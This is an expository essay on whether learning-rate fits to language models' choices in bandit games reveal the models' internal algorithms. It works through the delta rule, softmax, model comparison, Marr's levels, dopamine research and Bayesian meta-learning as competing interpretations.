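# Do Behavioral Model Fits Reveal the Algorithms Language Models Run?

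## Fitting learning models to a language model's choices

In cognitive psychology, a learning model is a short set of equations that predicts a person's or animal's next choice from their earlier choices and what those choices earned. Psychologists fit the model by finding the parameter values that best predict the choices they recorded. One parameter, the learning rate, sets how much a single new outcome shifts the learner's expectations, and it is often the main quantity a study is used to estimate. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the same method to large language models. They have a language model play a simple game for points, fit a learning model to its choices, and report a learning rate for it, much as they would for a human participant.

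Some of them then treat that number as a fact about how the language model works. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices of Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic language model, and concluded that it learns more from pleasant surprises than from disappointments (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024). Wang, Ward and Zhang wrote that their fit "revealed the underlying strategies" of three newer language models (*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, 2026). To judge such claims, readers need some detail about the game, the equations and the statistics.

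### A bandit game as a prompt

The usual game is a bandit, whose name comes from the slot machine, the "one-armed bandit". The player chooses again and again between options, typically two, that pay out at random with odds the player does not know. People play it on a screen. A language model plays it in text, and one round might look like this:

> You are playing two slot machines, F and J. Each pays 1 dollar or nothing, and you do not know the odds. Win as much as you can in 100 plays.
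>
> Play 1: machine F paid 1 dollar.
> Play 2: machine F paid nothing.
> Play 3: machine F paid 1 dollar.
>
> This is play 4. Reply with one letter, F or J.

Real prompts are a little more elaborate. Schubert and colleagues described four casinos with two machines each and had Claude visit every casino 24 times, in random order. Each visit paid half a dollar or nothing. Wang and colleagues cast the player as a space explorer who looks for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. They also limited the reply to one token (a word or part of a word), so the language model could not write out any reasoning.

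If the model replies F, the researchers' program draws a reward, adds a line to the list ("Play 4: machine F paid nothing") and sends the whole prompt again for play 5. By play 100 the list has 99 lines. This list, the choice history, is the only thing that changes during the game. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training that determine how it responds to text, stay fixed. A person's brain presumably changes from one play to the next, but a language model has access to play 1 at play 100 only because the prompt still includes it.

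In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior that comes from the prompt alone, with no change to the weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning, cautiously qualified as "apparent", for the special case in which the prompt is a growing record of the language model's own actions and rewards.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave six language models records of past attempts with their rewards, on four benchmarks. Flipping, randomizing or deleting the rewards left the improvement almost unchanged, and shuffled or corrupted records of the attempts worked as well as real ones. This doesn't carry over directly to bandits, where the rewards are the only clue to which machine is better, so a language model that reliably finds the better machine must be using them somehow. But the result is a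 good reason not to infer from a rising score alone that reward drives the improvement, as the learning models that psychologists fit assume.

### The delta rule and softmax

The standard learning model for bandits is the delta rule, also known as the Rescorla-Wagner model after the two psychologists who proposed it in 1972. It gives each option a value $V$, an estimate of what the option pays. After each play, the value of the chosen option moves toward the reward by a fixed fraction of the gap:

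$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(r_t - V_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on trial $t$, and the difference in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the value expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the chosen option's value never changes, and at 1 it is replaced by the latest reward. The value of the unchosen option does not change.

The prompt above is enough for a worked run. Give both machines a starting value of 0.5 and set the learning rate to 0.3.

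| Play | Reward from F | Value of F before | Prediction error | Value of F after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.65 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.6185 |

Machine J, still untried, remains at 0.5. The model now needs a way to get from values to a choice, and the usual one is the softmax rule. For two options it reads

$$P(F) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_F - V_J)}}$$

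where $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly a difference in value decides the choice. With $\beta = 0$ the learner flips a coin. With $\beta = 5$, the values 0.6185 and 0.5 give a probability of about 0.64 that it plays F next. With $\beta = 50$ the same small difference would make F all but certain.

The inverse temperature is different from the language model's own temperature setting, which controls how random its generated text is. Schubert and colleagues set the language model's temperature to zero, which makes it give more or less the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt. The fitted softmax still assigns probabilities such as 0.64 to its choices. These probabilities reflect what the delta rule fails to predict about a nearly deterministic system, rather than randomness in the system itself.

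The delta rule also has a second form, and it will matter. Substitute each step of the run above into the next, and the value of F after three plays becomes

$$0.343 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.147 \times 1 \;+\; 0.21 \times 0 \;+\; 0.3 \times 1 \;=\; 0.6185$$

The latest reward has weight 0.3, the one before it 0.3 × 0.7, the one before that 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, and the starting value gets the remaining weight. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a closely related rule in this way because it makes the fitting problem easier to analyze. A bandit player can therefore arrive at 0.6185 in two ways. It can keep a running value and correct it after every play, or it can keep no value and add up all past rewards each time, giving older ones less weight. The second procedure seems inefficient for a rat, but a language model has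 the complete list of rewards in its context on every trial.

Psychologists use many extensions of the delta rule. The one behind the claim about pleasant surprises has separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. Schubert and colleagues estimated these at 0.87 and 0.10 for Claude v1.3. A learner with those rates would raise its estimate for machine F from 0.5 to 0.935 after a win, but lower it only to 0.45 after a loss.

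### What a good fit means

Researchers estimate a learning rate, which they can't observe directly, by trying out parameter values and keeping those that make the recorded choices most probable. Wilson and Collins (2019) demonstrate the procedure on a two-armed bandit task in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a standard guide for psychologists. For any pair of parameter values, the learning model gives a probability for each choice the player made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the data. In practice, researchers add up the logarithms, because a product of hundreds of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

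Suppose the language model picked F on all four plays. With a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 5, the delta rule gives these choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.68, 0.44 and 0.64. The third is low because the loss on play 2 pushed the estimated value of F below that of J, which made J the more likely choice on play 3. The log-likelihood of the four choices is −2.33. With a learning rate of 0.1 it is −2.56, so 0.3 describes them better. In a real fit, a computer searches for the pair of parameters that best describes a hundred choices or more, though quite different pairs can fit about equally well. Researchers often refine this method. Schubert and colleagues added a mild prior preference for some parameter values over others, and Wang and colleagues assumed that all runs of a given language model draw their parameters from one shared distribution.

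A high likelihood means little without something to compare it with, and a model with more parameters will almost always reach a higher one. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case: a "model" with one parameter per choice, each equal to the choice the person made. It fits perfectly and explains nothing. Model comparison therefore charges for parameters. The most common charge is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

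$$\text{BIC} = k \ln N - 2 \ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of choices and $L$ the likelihood at the best-fitting values. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. With 96 choices, as in the casino game, each additional parameter adds a penalty of $\ln 96$, about 4.6 points, so a second learning rate lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3.

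Schubert and colleagues converted the BIC scores into probabilities. A model's probability is its value of $e^{-\text{BIC}/2}$ divided by the sum of those values over all the models compared. If two models are compared and their scores differ by 5 points, their probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.08. In the casino game, the version with two learning rates averaged a probability of 0.93 against the version with one.

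The 0.93 is the probability that the two-rate model generated Claude's choices, assuming that one of the two models did and that both were equally plausible beforehand. It is therefore not the probability that Claude learns with two learning rates. If the researchers added a third model that predicted the choices better, the 0.93 could fall to nearly zero. Whatever the scoring rule, a model comparison can only identify the best of the models that the researchers included.

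A lot then depends on who the competitors are. Wilson and Collins insist that they should have a genuine chance, and their own list for the bandit has five entries:

- a player who presses buttons at random, perhaps with a favorite
- a player who repeats whatever just won and leaves whatever just lost, with occasional slips
- the delta rule with softmax
- a "choice kernel", which makes the player more likely to repeat recent choices whether or not they paid
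- a mixture of the delta rule and the choice kernel

If the delta rule fits better than the random player, that shows only that the choices aren't random. Fitting better than the choice kernel is more informative, because a player that repeats choices out of habit can look very much like a slow learner.

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play 200 games of 100 trials in each condition, and fitted only one learning model, the delta rule with softmax, to their choices. When both planets gave a reward a quarter of the time, the typical learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and the inverse temperature was practically 5 everywhere. They interpreted these values as a strategy in which the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, and so get stuck on whichever planet happened to give a reward early.

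But 5 was also the highest inverse temperature that their fit allowed, and Wilson and Collins warn that an estimate at the edge of its permitted range is often a red flag. Some arithmetic suggests that it is one here, assuming that a find is coded as 1 and an empty trip as 0. A planet that yields a find on a quarter of trips ends up with a value around 0.25, while the untried planet keeps its starting value of 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, softmax then makes the player stay with probability 0.78, which means switching on about one trial in five. At the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after a loss only about 3% of the time. The fitted model seems unable to stay with a planet as consistently as the language models do. Wang and colleagues maintain that the ceiling reflects a real feature of the language models. Yet in their list of future work they also allow that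 it might come from a misspecified model, and suggest adding a tendency to repeat past choices, which is roughly what the choice kernel does.

Before interpreting any parameter, careful modelers also test parameter recovery. They simulate players whose learning rates they know, fit the model to the simulated choices, and check whether the fit returns the known values. Wilson and Collins did this with a thousand simulated delta-rule players and got good agreement for inverse temperatures between 1 and 10, and worse agreement outside that range. They call even a successful recovery the best case, though, because the simulated players do run the delta rule. Whatever produces a real participant's choices is probably more complicated than any of the candidate models. Successful recovery shows that the method can measure a learning rate in a system that has one, but not whether a given language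 model has one.

### Marr's three levels

The terms for that separate matter come from David Marr, a neuroscientist who argued in 1982 that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the right solution is. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach its solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

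One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the order in which the cashier scans the groceries doesn't change the bill. At the algorithmic level, one register might add each price to a running total, while another stores the prices and sums them at the end. Either procedure could run on gears or on a chip. A customer who sees only the final bill can check that the register adds correctly but can't tell whether it kept a running total.

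*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. Its computational-level analysis starts from the training objective, which is to predict the next token of a text. This suggests that models will perform better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should be irrelevant, and researchers find that they do. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. At the implementation level, researchers replace some of the network's internal activity and see what changes in the output.

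For the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues recommend the methods of experimental psychology, which infer process from behavior. Their example is language models that also take images. When several objects appear together, these models make mistakes such as reporting a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle, and they make more of them the more features the objects share. People make the same mistakes when they have to take in many things at once, and Ku and colleagues infer that the models process the objects in parallel. This inference is stronger because parallel processing predicts an unusual pattern of errors that few other processes would produce.

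A fitted learning rate is harder to assign to one level. At the computational level, the 0.3 from the worked run describes how quickly old rewards lose their influence on choice. Discounting old rewards is sensible if the machines change their odds over time, but it wastes information if they don't. As with the cash register, any procedure that produces the same relation between the choice history and the next choice would fit this description. At the algorithmic level, 0.3 means that the system holds a value for machine F, computes the gap between this value and the latest reward, and adds 30% of the gap to the value. The equation and the BIC are the same in both readings.

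Psychologists who study animals have a reason to favor the algorithmic reading. *Reinforcement learning with Marr* (Niv and Langdon, 2016) says that many see reinforcement learning as the poster child for Marr's three levels, because a theory of how to maximize reward leads to algorithms that strikingly resemble signals in the brain. The belief that animals compute prediction errors therefore rests on brain recordings as well as choices. Researchers who fit the delta rule to a language model use the same equation, but the animal recordings are not evidence about a language model.

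Language models also differ from brains in how they process input. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that the transformer, the type of network behind all modern language models, takes in its whole input in a single pass. Older networks read word by word and kept a running summary, which could naturally have stored a running value. If the learning rate describes an algorithm that a transformer runs, the value updates must happen within one pass over the choice history, which the model repeats from scratch on every trial. Nothing obvious rules this out, but the delta rule's good score is based on the model's choices, which don't include any observation of these updates.

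Keller and Eisenmann also note that a language model's algorithm is in one sense known, since its software specifies every matrix multiplication. The procedure that its billions of trained parameters together carry out when it makes a decision remains obscure, and this is the procedure people argue about when they ask which algorithm a language model runs. The boundaries of the algorithmic level are also not sharp. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that some work in cognitive science blurs the line between the computational and algorithmic levels.

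### The question and three answers

If a delta rule predicts a language model's choices well and beats strong competing models, does the language model store value estimates and update them using prediction errors?

Realists about the fitted model hold that it does reveal the network's algorithm, or at least probably does. On this view, the variables and updates in the equations correspond to states and processes inside the network, and the good fit is evidence for this. Schubert and colleagues use realist language when they write that in-context learning "implements an asymmetric updating rule". On the as-if view, the fitted model summarizes and predicts behavior, and using it implies nothing about whether its variables exist in the network. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, come close to this view when they say that the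 explanations from their fitted model "remain behavioral", although they also use the model as a source of hypotheses about mechanism and look for its variables in a network's internal activity.

The remaining answer is that the question is a good one but choices alone cannot settle it, because different algorithms can produce the same choices. A similar point comes up wherever researchers compare language models with people. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) raises the worry that a system may solve a task as people do at Marr's computational level while using different representations and steps. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, reports the same objection from several of them. People who take this view can still look for the algorithm, but they want other evidence, either from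 experiments in which rival algorithms predict different choices (the two-step task, where one choice leads to another, is the best-known attempt) or from inside the network.

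## The case that a good fit says how the model learns

Realists first point out that the delta rule with softmax has only two free parameters, or three if good and bad surprises get separate learning rates. A language model has billions of weights and could respond to a choice history in many ways, such as favoring certain letters, counting wins or copying the last line. When such a simple rule predicts the language model's choices better than its competitors do, the simplest explanation seems to be that the language model does something close to what the equations describe.

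Realists also have evidence beyond one good fit. The same equations describe choices in new games, and the fitted parameters change in ways that make sense when researchers change the game. Equations that only summarized one set of choices would probably fail in both situations.

Hardly anyone disputes that the delta rule would probably fit a language model's choices well if the model stored values and corrected them by prediction errors. Realists also have to hold that the delta rule would probably fit badly if the model worked in some other way. Their argument depends mainly on this second claim, and they count every new task or manipulation under which the delta rule still fits well as support for it.

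Researchers who hold this view rarely defend it at length, but it shows in how they describe their methods. Schubert and colleagues present model fitting as a complement to existing tools for explaining machine-learning systems. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, fitted learning models to provide "an interpretable, mechanistic account" of in-context learning. Beyond bandit tasks, the Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* adds psychologists' models to the tools of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs.

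### Claude at the slot machines

The case began with the asymmetry between good and bad surprises in Claude's choices. Schubert and colleagues took their tasks from experiments on people, so they knew in advance which patterns to look for. Claude chose between two machines in each of four casinos. In two casinos, both machines paid at the same rate, on a quarter of plays in one casino and three quarters in the other. In the remaining two, one machine paid on a quarter of plays and the other on three quarters. Claude played 50 runs of 96 visits, and the average reward it missed by not choosing the better machine fell from 0.09 on the first visit to 0.05 on the last, much as it does for people.

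The language model is identified as Claude v1.3 in the February 2024 preprint and as Claude-1.2 in the version published that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The results are nearly the same in both. The ICML version reports a probability of 0.94 for the model with two learning rates, with fitted rates of 0.86 for outcomes better than expected and 0.08 for outcomes worse than expected. People show a weaker form of the same asymmetry in this task.

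The conference paper also reports the asymmetry in seven more language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and four versions of Meta's Llama 2. In Claude-1.2, it persisted when Schubert and colleagues added a third or fourth machine to each casino and when they changed the size of the rewards.

The second experiment helps test whether language models just react more strongly to lines that report a win, which would be a much simpler explanation than a learning rule. The prompt also listed what the unchosen machine would have paid, and the fitted model had four learning rates, for good and bad surprises on the chosen machine and on the unchosen one. Good surprises again counted more than bad ones for the chosen machine, but bad surprises counted more for the unchosen machine. A general sensitivity to wins would have produced the same asymmetry for both machines.

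Schubert and colleagues then reduced the four rates to two, one for outcomes that confirm Claude's choice (a win on the machine it picked or a loss on the one it passed over) and one for outcomes that disconfirm it. This model beat the four-rate version with an average probability of 0.93. Chambon and colleagues had found this confirmation bias in people in 2020. A habit of repeating earlier choices could also produce such rates, so the reversal doesn't rule out every other explanation.

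For the realist, the third experiment is probably the most persuasive. In half of the casinos, 40 of Claude's own plays alternated at random with 40 plays that the prompt attributed to someone else. Claude used the other player's results, since it missed less reward in these mixed casinos than in those where it played alone. On its own plays, the fitted learning rates were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's results, one rate was enough for both. The asymmetry depended on who had made the choice, even though the machines and payouts were of the same kind.

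*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a similar effect outside bandits. Language models favored their own first answer when they reconsidered a question. The effect disappeared when the first answer came from another language model.

There are two reasons for caution about the third experiment. First, the prompt told Claude that the other player's rewards would not count toward its total, so the experiment changed the stakes as well as who made the choice. Second, the model with a single learning rate for the other player had only a moderate average probability, 0.78. If a second rate had not improved the fit at all, the BIC penalty for 240 free choices would have given the simpler model a probability of about 0.94. The asymmetry for the other player's results may therefore be small rather than absent.

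Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers on these games. Each one played thousands of bandits with randomly drawn odds while training adjusted its weights to increase its total reward. They then froze the weights and gave the networks the same three tasks as Claude. These networks are meta-learned agents, because they learn each new bandit through their internal activity alone. They outperformed both Claude and people, and delta-rule fits to their choices showed the same three patterns, including the reversal for unchosen machines and the single rate for forced plays.

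This result gives the realist some support. The agents never read any human text, so the asymmetry can't simply be something that language models copy from people's writing about luck and gambling. But the training rewarded only good play, and Schubert and colleagues point out that such training tends to produce approximately Bayes-optimal learners. An as-if reader would explain their behavior without any stored learning rates. The delta rule fits these agents too, but the fit alone doesn't show whether they use it internally.

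### Relative values in five tasks

Hayes and colleagues extended the approach to a different question, and their study better tests whether a fitted model carries over. They ran four language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama-2-70b-chat and Mixtral-8x7B) on five bandit tasks from earlier experiments on people. Each language model did each task 30 times with each of two prompts, for 1,200 runs in all, at temperature zero.

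The machines came in fixed groups, mostly pairs. In one task, the machines in the four pairs paid averages of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. During training, the language model chose within these pairs and saw what both machines had paid. It then took a transfer test, choosing between machines from different pairs without feedback.

The transfer test distinguishes two ways of learning. A player who remembers how much each machine pays will choose the $21 machine over the $18 machine, but one who remembers only how each machine did against its partner will choose the $18 machine, because it was the better of its pair and the $21 machine was the worse of its own. People often make this mistake, and so did the language models. In the task with these four pairs, a player who maximized reward would choose the machine with the higher relative value on 62.5% of the relevant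 trials. The language models chose it on 72%, and on 93% with a second prompt that stated how the two payouts compared in each round.

To account for this, Hayes and colleagues changed what the delta rule learns from. It no longer receives the raw reward but a mixture of two scores:

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x^{\text{ABS}} + \omega\,x^{\text{REL}}$$

Here $x^{\text{ABS}}$ places the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 across all rewards seen so far, and $x^{\text{REL}}$ does the same using only the rewards from the current round. With two machines in a round, the better one gets a relative score of 1 and the worse one 0. The parameter $\omega$ sets the weight of the relative score. Its average fitted value was 0.131 with the neutral prompt and 0.264 with the prompt that compared payouts. Applied to the two machines above, and ignoring the random variation in what they paid, these averages give the following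 values:

| Machine | Absolute score | Relative score | Value at ω = 0.131 | Value at ω = 0.264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 (better of its pair) | 0.14 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| $21 (worse of its pair) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A weight of about an eighth is enough to cancel the three-dollar difference, and with the larger weight the fitted player clearly prefers the worse machine.

The eight candidate models combined absolute or partly relative scores with one or two learning rates and one or two inverse temperatures. Models with relative scores won the comparison more often in every task except one, in which machines gave either one point or nothing. Learning rates were again much higher for confirming outcomes than for disconfirming ones, 0.48 against 0.17 with the neutral prompt. The asymmetry Schubert and colleagues reported thus also appeared in other tasks, in a set of language models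 that included one new family, Mixtral.

This is close to what the realist asks for. A single set of learned values has to account for choices between machines that never appeared together, which is harder than predicting the fortieth choice within a familiar pair. The parameter for relative value, $\omega$, also rose when the prompt drew attention to relative value. But Hayes and colleagues estimated the parameters separately for each task, language model and prompt, so only the form of the equations carried over. They also fitted the parameters to the transfer choices along with the training choices. The increase in $\omega$ is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prompt that states which machine paid more should make choices depend more on that fact under almost any mechanism.

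Hayes, Yax and Palminteri vary in how they describe their result. In the conclusion of the 2024 paper, they write only that a simple learning algorithm approximates the behavior well, which is weaker than a mechanistic account. The journal version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025), has "encoding" in its title, a word for a process inside the system, but "behavioral signatures" in its abstract.

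### Newer language models

Wang and colleagues used fitted learning rates to explain why DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 stubbornly stick to one choice. They wrote that they fitted the delta rule to explain the observed patterns "mechanistically". The models chose repeatedly between two planets. When one planet paid on three quarters of trips and the other on one quarter, the models chose the better planet on 95% to 98% of trials at the least random settings and hardly ever checked the other. The fitted learning rates were between 0.17 and 0.33, somewhat higher than when the planets paid equally. In both conditions, the inverse temperature was almost always at its upper limit of 5, and the researchers attributed the stubbornness to slow learning and near-deterministic choice.

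Wang and colleagues also varied the language models' temperature setting from 0 to 2. This is a useful test of whether fitted parameters respond sensibly, because it is one of the few manipulations with a predictable effect on one of them. More random output should lower the fitted inverse temperature. With two equal planets, DeepSeek's rate of switching after a loss rose from about 3% to about 15%, but the fitted inverse temperatures of all three language models stayed between 4.998 and 5. Wang and colleagues concluded that the language models are "parameter-locked" and use the same underlying strategy at every setting. The fit's upper limit of 5 is a more likely reason, because an estimate held at that limit can't reflect moderate changes in randomness. The fitted value did drop once, to 0.93, when Gemini-2.5 played the unequal planets at the highest temperature, switched after about half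 of its losses and gave some invalid replies.

The study can't show whether these newer language models share Claude's asymmetry, because its delta rule has only one learning rate. Claude's two rates would make a player stubborn too. Starting from 0, one find would raise a planet's value to 0.86, and five empty trips in a row would lower it only to 0.57. For such a player, the best-fitting single rate might be a low one, as a compromise between a very high rate and a very low one.

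In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five language models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 120 people on the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which give large immediate payouts but lose money in the long run. All five language models did better than people and had higher fitted learning rates. Li and colleagues took the differences in fitted parameters as signs of "fundamental differences in underlying cognitive processes".

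This may well agree with the low rates that Wang and colleagues found, because the two learning rates measure different things. Li and colleagues used a decay rule. In its usual form, every deck's value shrinks on each trial to a fixed fraction of itself, and the chosen deck then gains the new outcome. They call this fraction the learning rate and interpret a high one as heavier reliance on accumulated past outcomes. In the delta rule, a high learning rate means that old outcomes fade quickly. A high rate in the decay rule and a low rate in the delta rule therefore both describe a long memory. This is uncomfortable for a realist, since the two equations describe different steps and a language model that runs one presumably doesn't run the other, and neither study tests one rule against the other.

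### The dopamine precedent

Realists can point to a case where this kind of inference succeeded. Learning theorists proposed prediction errors to explain behavior, and neuroscientists later found a brain signal that closely resembles them.

The signal comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these neurons while monkeys learned that a light or a sound announced a drop of juice. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched the recordings to the temporal-difference error, a version of the prediction error for tasks with several steps:

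$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value of the current situation, $V(s_{t+1})$ that of the next one, and $\gamma$ a factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the juice is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 1 and the signal arrives without warning, the theory gives these errors:

| Situation | Error at the signal | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice comes | 0 | +1 |
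| After learning, juice comes | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, juice does not come | +1 | −1 |

At first the dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the juice came. After training they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing fell below its resting level at about the moment it was due. This last result is hard to explain if dopamine simply marks reward or surprise, because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment. The firing must depend on an expectation of the juice and of when it will come.

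In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, Bayer and Glimcher (2005) found that the size of the neurons' response followed the difference between the current reward and a weighted average of earlier ones, which is the delta rule written as a sum over past rewards. The match held only for outcomes that were better than expected. The neurons also continued to track prediction errors when these errors had little influence on what the monkey did. In that situation, a model fitted to the monkey's behavior would have been a poor guide to a computation in its brain.

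*Dopamine-Dependent Prediction Errors Underpin Reward-Seeking Behaviour in Humans* (Pessiglione et al., 2006) combined the approaches. The researchers computed prediction errors with a learning model, looked for them in brain scans, and gave some participants a drug that boosts dopamine and others a drug that blocks it. Participants given the first drug had a larger prediction-error signal and chose the better option more often. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg et al., 2013) tested the role of prediction errors more directly in rats. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if the reward is already fully predicted, because there is no prediction error. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons with light at the moment of reward, the rats learned about the cue anyway.

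The inference worked in this case because researchers could measure the theory's hidden variable separately from the behavior the theory was meant to explain. The measurements had an unusual pattern that the theory predicted and simpler ideas did not. When researchers changed the measured signal directly, learning changed too.

A fit to Claude's choices gives a similar hidden variable, a prediction error for each of the 96 visits, but nothing to compare it with. More choices would make the estimated errors more precise, but they would still be estimates from choices. Changing the prompt can't replace Steinberg's experiment either, because it changes the language model's input rather than the supposed error signal itself.

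Schubert and colleagues acknowledge in the conference paper's discussion that some other process could be producing the pattern of learning rates, and they propose two experiments. Researchers could disable the units in the network that encode negative prediction errors, which should make the optimism stronger. Or they could swap the activity of the units for positive and negative errors, which should turn the optimism into pessimism. Both experiments depend on such units existing, and finding them requires access to the network's internal activity. Outside researchers have that access for Llama 2, which showed the same asymmetry, but not for Claude.

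## The case that fitted models are only as-if descriptions

Suppose researchers searched inside Llama 2 and found no units for negative prediction errors. A realist about the fitted model would have to revise their view, but someone who holds the as-if view would not, because they expect a simple equation to summarize the choices well whenever a network has become good at a task whose best solution is simple.

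If good solutions to bandit tasks all look roughly like delta rules, a delta rule will fit networks that work in very different ways, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. This weakens the realist argument that a simple rule would probably fit badly if the network worked in some other way.

### Billiards, memory and bandits

The best-known statement of the idea comes from economics. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman thought one could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the relevant mathematics, judges every angle by eye and calculates the best path for the ball. No player does this, but Friedman trusted the predictions because a player who couldn't reach roughly the same results by some means wouldn't be an expert. He used the same argument to defend the economist's assumption that firms maximize profits.

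Friedman held that the realism of a theory's assumptions is not a test of the theory separate from the accuracy of its predictions. An as-if reading of language models doesn't require that view. Someone can reject it, and care a great deal about how a network works, while still thinking that a fitted learning rate doesn't show how it works. Economists still argue about Friedman's essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book about it, reports that some credit his principles for the success of their field and others blame them for its failure.

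In psychology, Marr's computational level made this a distinct kind of explanation, and in 1990 John Anderson turned it into a method called rational analysis. The researcher specifies the system's goal and environment, assumes as little as possible about its computing limits, works out the best behavior and compares it with the data. Anderson and Lael Schooler later applied the method to forgetting. The chance that a word turns up in a newspaper headline falls with the time since it last appeared, much as people's recall does. A memory that kept what it was likely to need would therefore forget at about the human rate. The analysis predicts the shape of the forgetting curve without any claim about how the brain stores a word.

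A rational analysis of a bandit task works out how quickly old rewards stop being useful, and a fitted learning rate would be an estimate of that. The analysis needs some reason to expect good solutions. Friedman pointed to the player's expertise, and psychologists usually point to evolution or experience. For neural networks the reason is more explicit, since training adjusts their weights to reduce a loss that engineers wrote down. Ku and colleagues point out that this objective is one of the few things about language models that researchers understand well.

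### Why training pushes networks toward Bayesian prediction

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) worked out what this pressure does to a meta-learned agent, the kind of network that Schubert and colleagues trained on thousands of bandits. In the simplest case, the network only predicts. Training draws a task at random, generates observations from it, and penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each observation. The network is not told which task was drawn.

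Take two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Training picks one of them at random for each sequence, and the first toss comes up heads. By Bayes's rule, the probability that this is the 80% coin is now 0.8, so the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

A network doesn't need Bayes's rule to arrive at 0.68. Of all the training sequences that begin with heads, 68% continue with heads, and so the prediction 0.68 has the lowest average loss. It costs 0.904 bits per toss, against 0.962 for a network that jumps to 0.8 and 1 for a network that stays at 0.5. (A bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2.)

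The general argument has the same form. Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of a sequence $\tau$ averaged over all training tasks, and $\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the network gives it. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,\log \pi(\tau)$$

and it is lowest when $\pi$ equals $P$. But $P$ is exactly what a Bayesian learner would use if it knew how often each task occurs and updated its beliefs after every observation. A network with enough capacity that reaches the minimum will therefore make the Bayesian learner's predictions. Ortega and colleagues write that such agents behave "as if they had a probabilistic model". When the network has to choose rather than predict, and training maximizes reward, the corresponding ideal is the Bayes-optimal player, who also tries uncertain options when the information is worth the cost.

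The ideal depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that ordinary meta-training produces agents that optimize only average reward, ignoring risk and how well they know the odds. It then describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to both.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) provide the best recent evidence that this reasoning works for transformers. They trained one small transformer on coins like the two above, and another on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. On tosses of the 20% and 80% coins, the first transformer did better than the second by 2.293 bits over 256 predictions, and the corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

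They also tested transformers on sequences from outside the training family. In one case, each token stood for a pair of symbols that evolved independently. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the labels so that the independence no longer held. The Bayesian predictor for the training family makes errors here that can be calculated in advance. After 1,024 tokens, its loss should still be 2.237 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knows the true source. The transformer's loss was 2.309 bits per token higher. The calculation used the training family and its prior distribution, with no parameter fitted to the transformer's behavior. Predicting a system's mistakes this closely with an as-if model is a far stronger result than fitting a delta rule to the same choices the rule is meant to explain.

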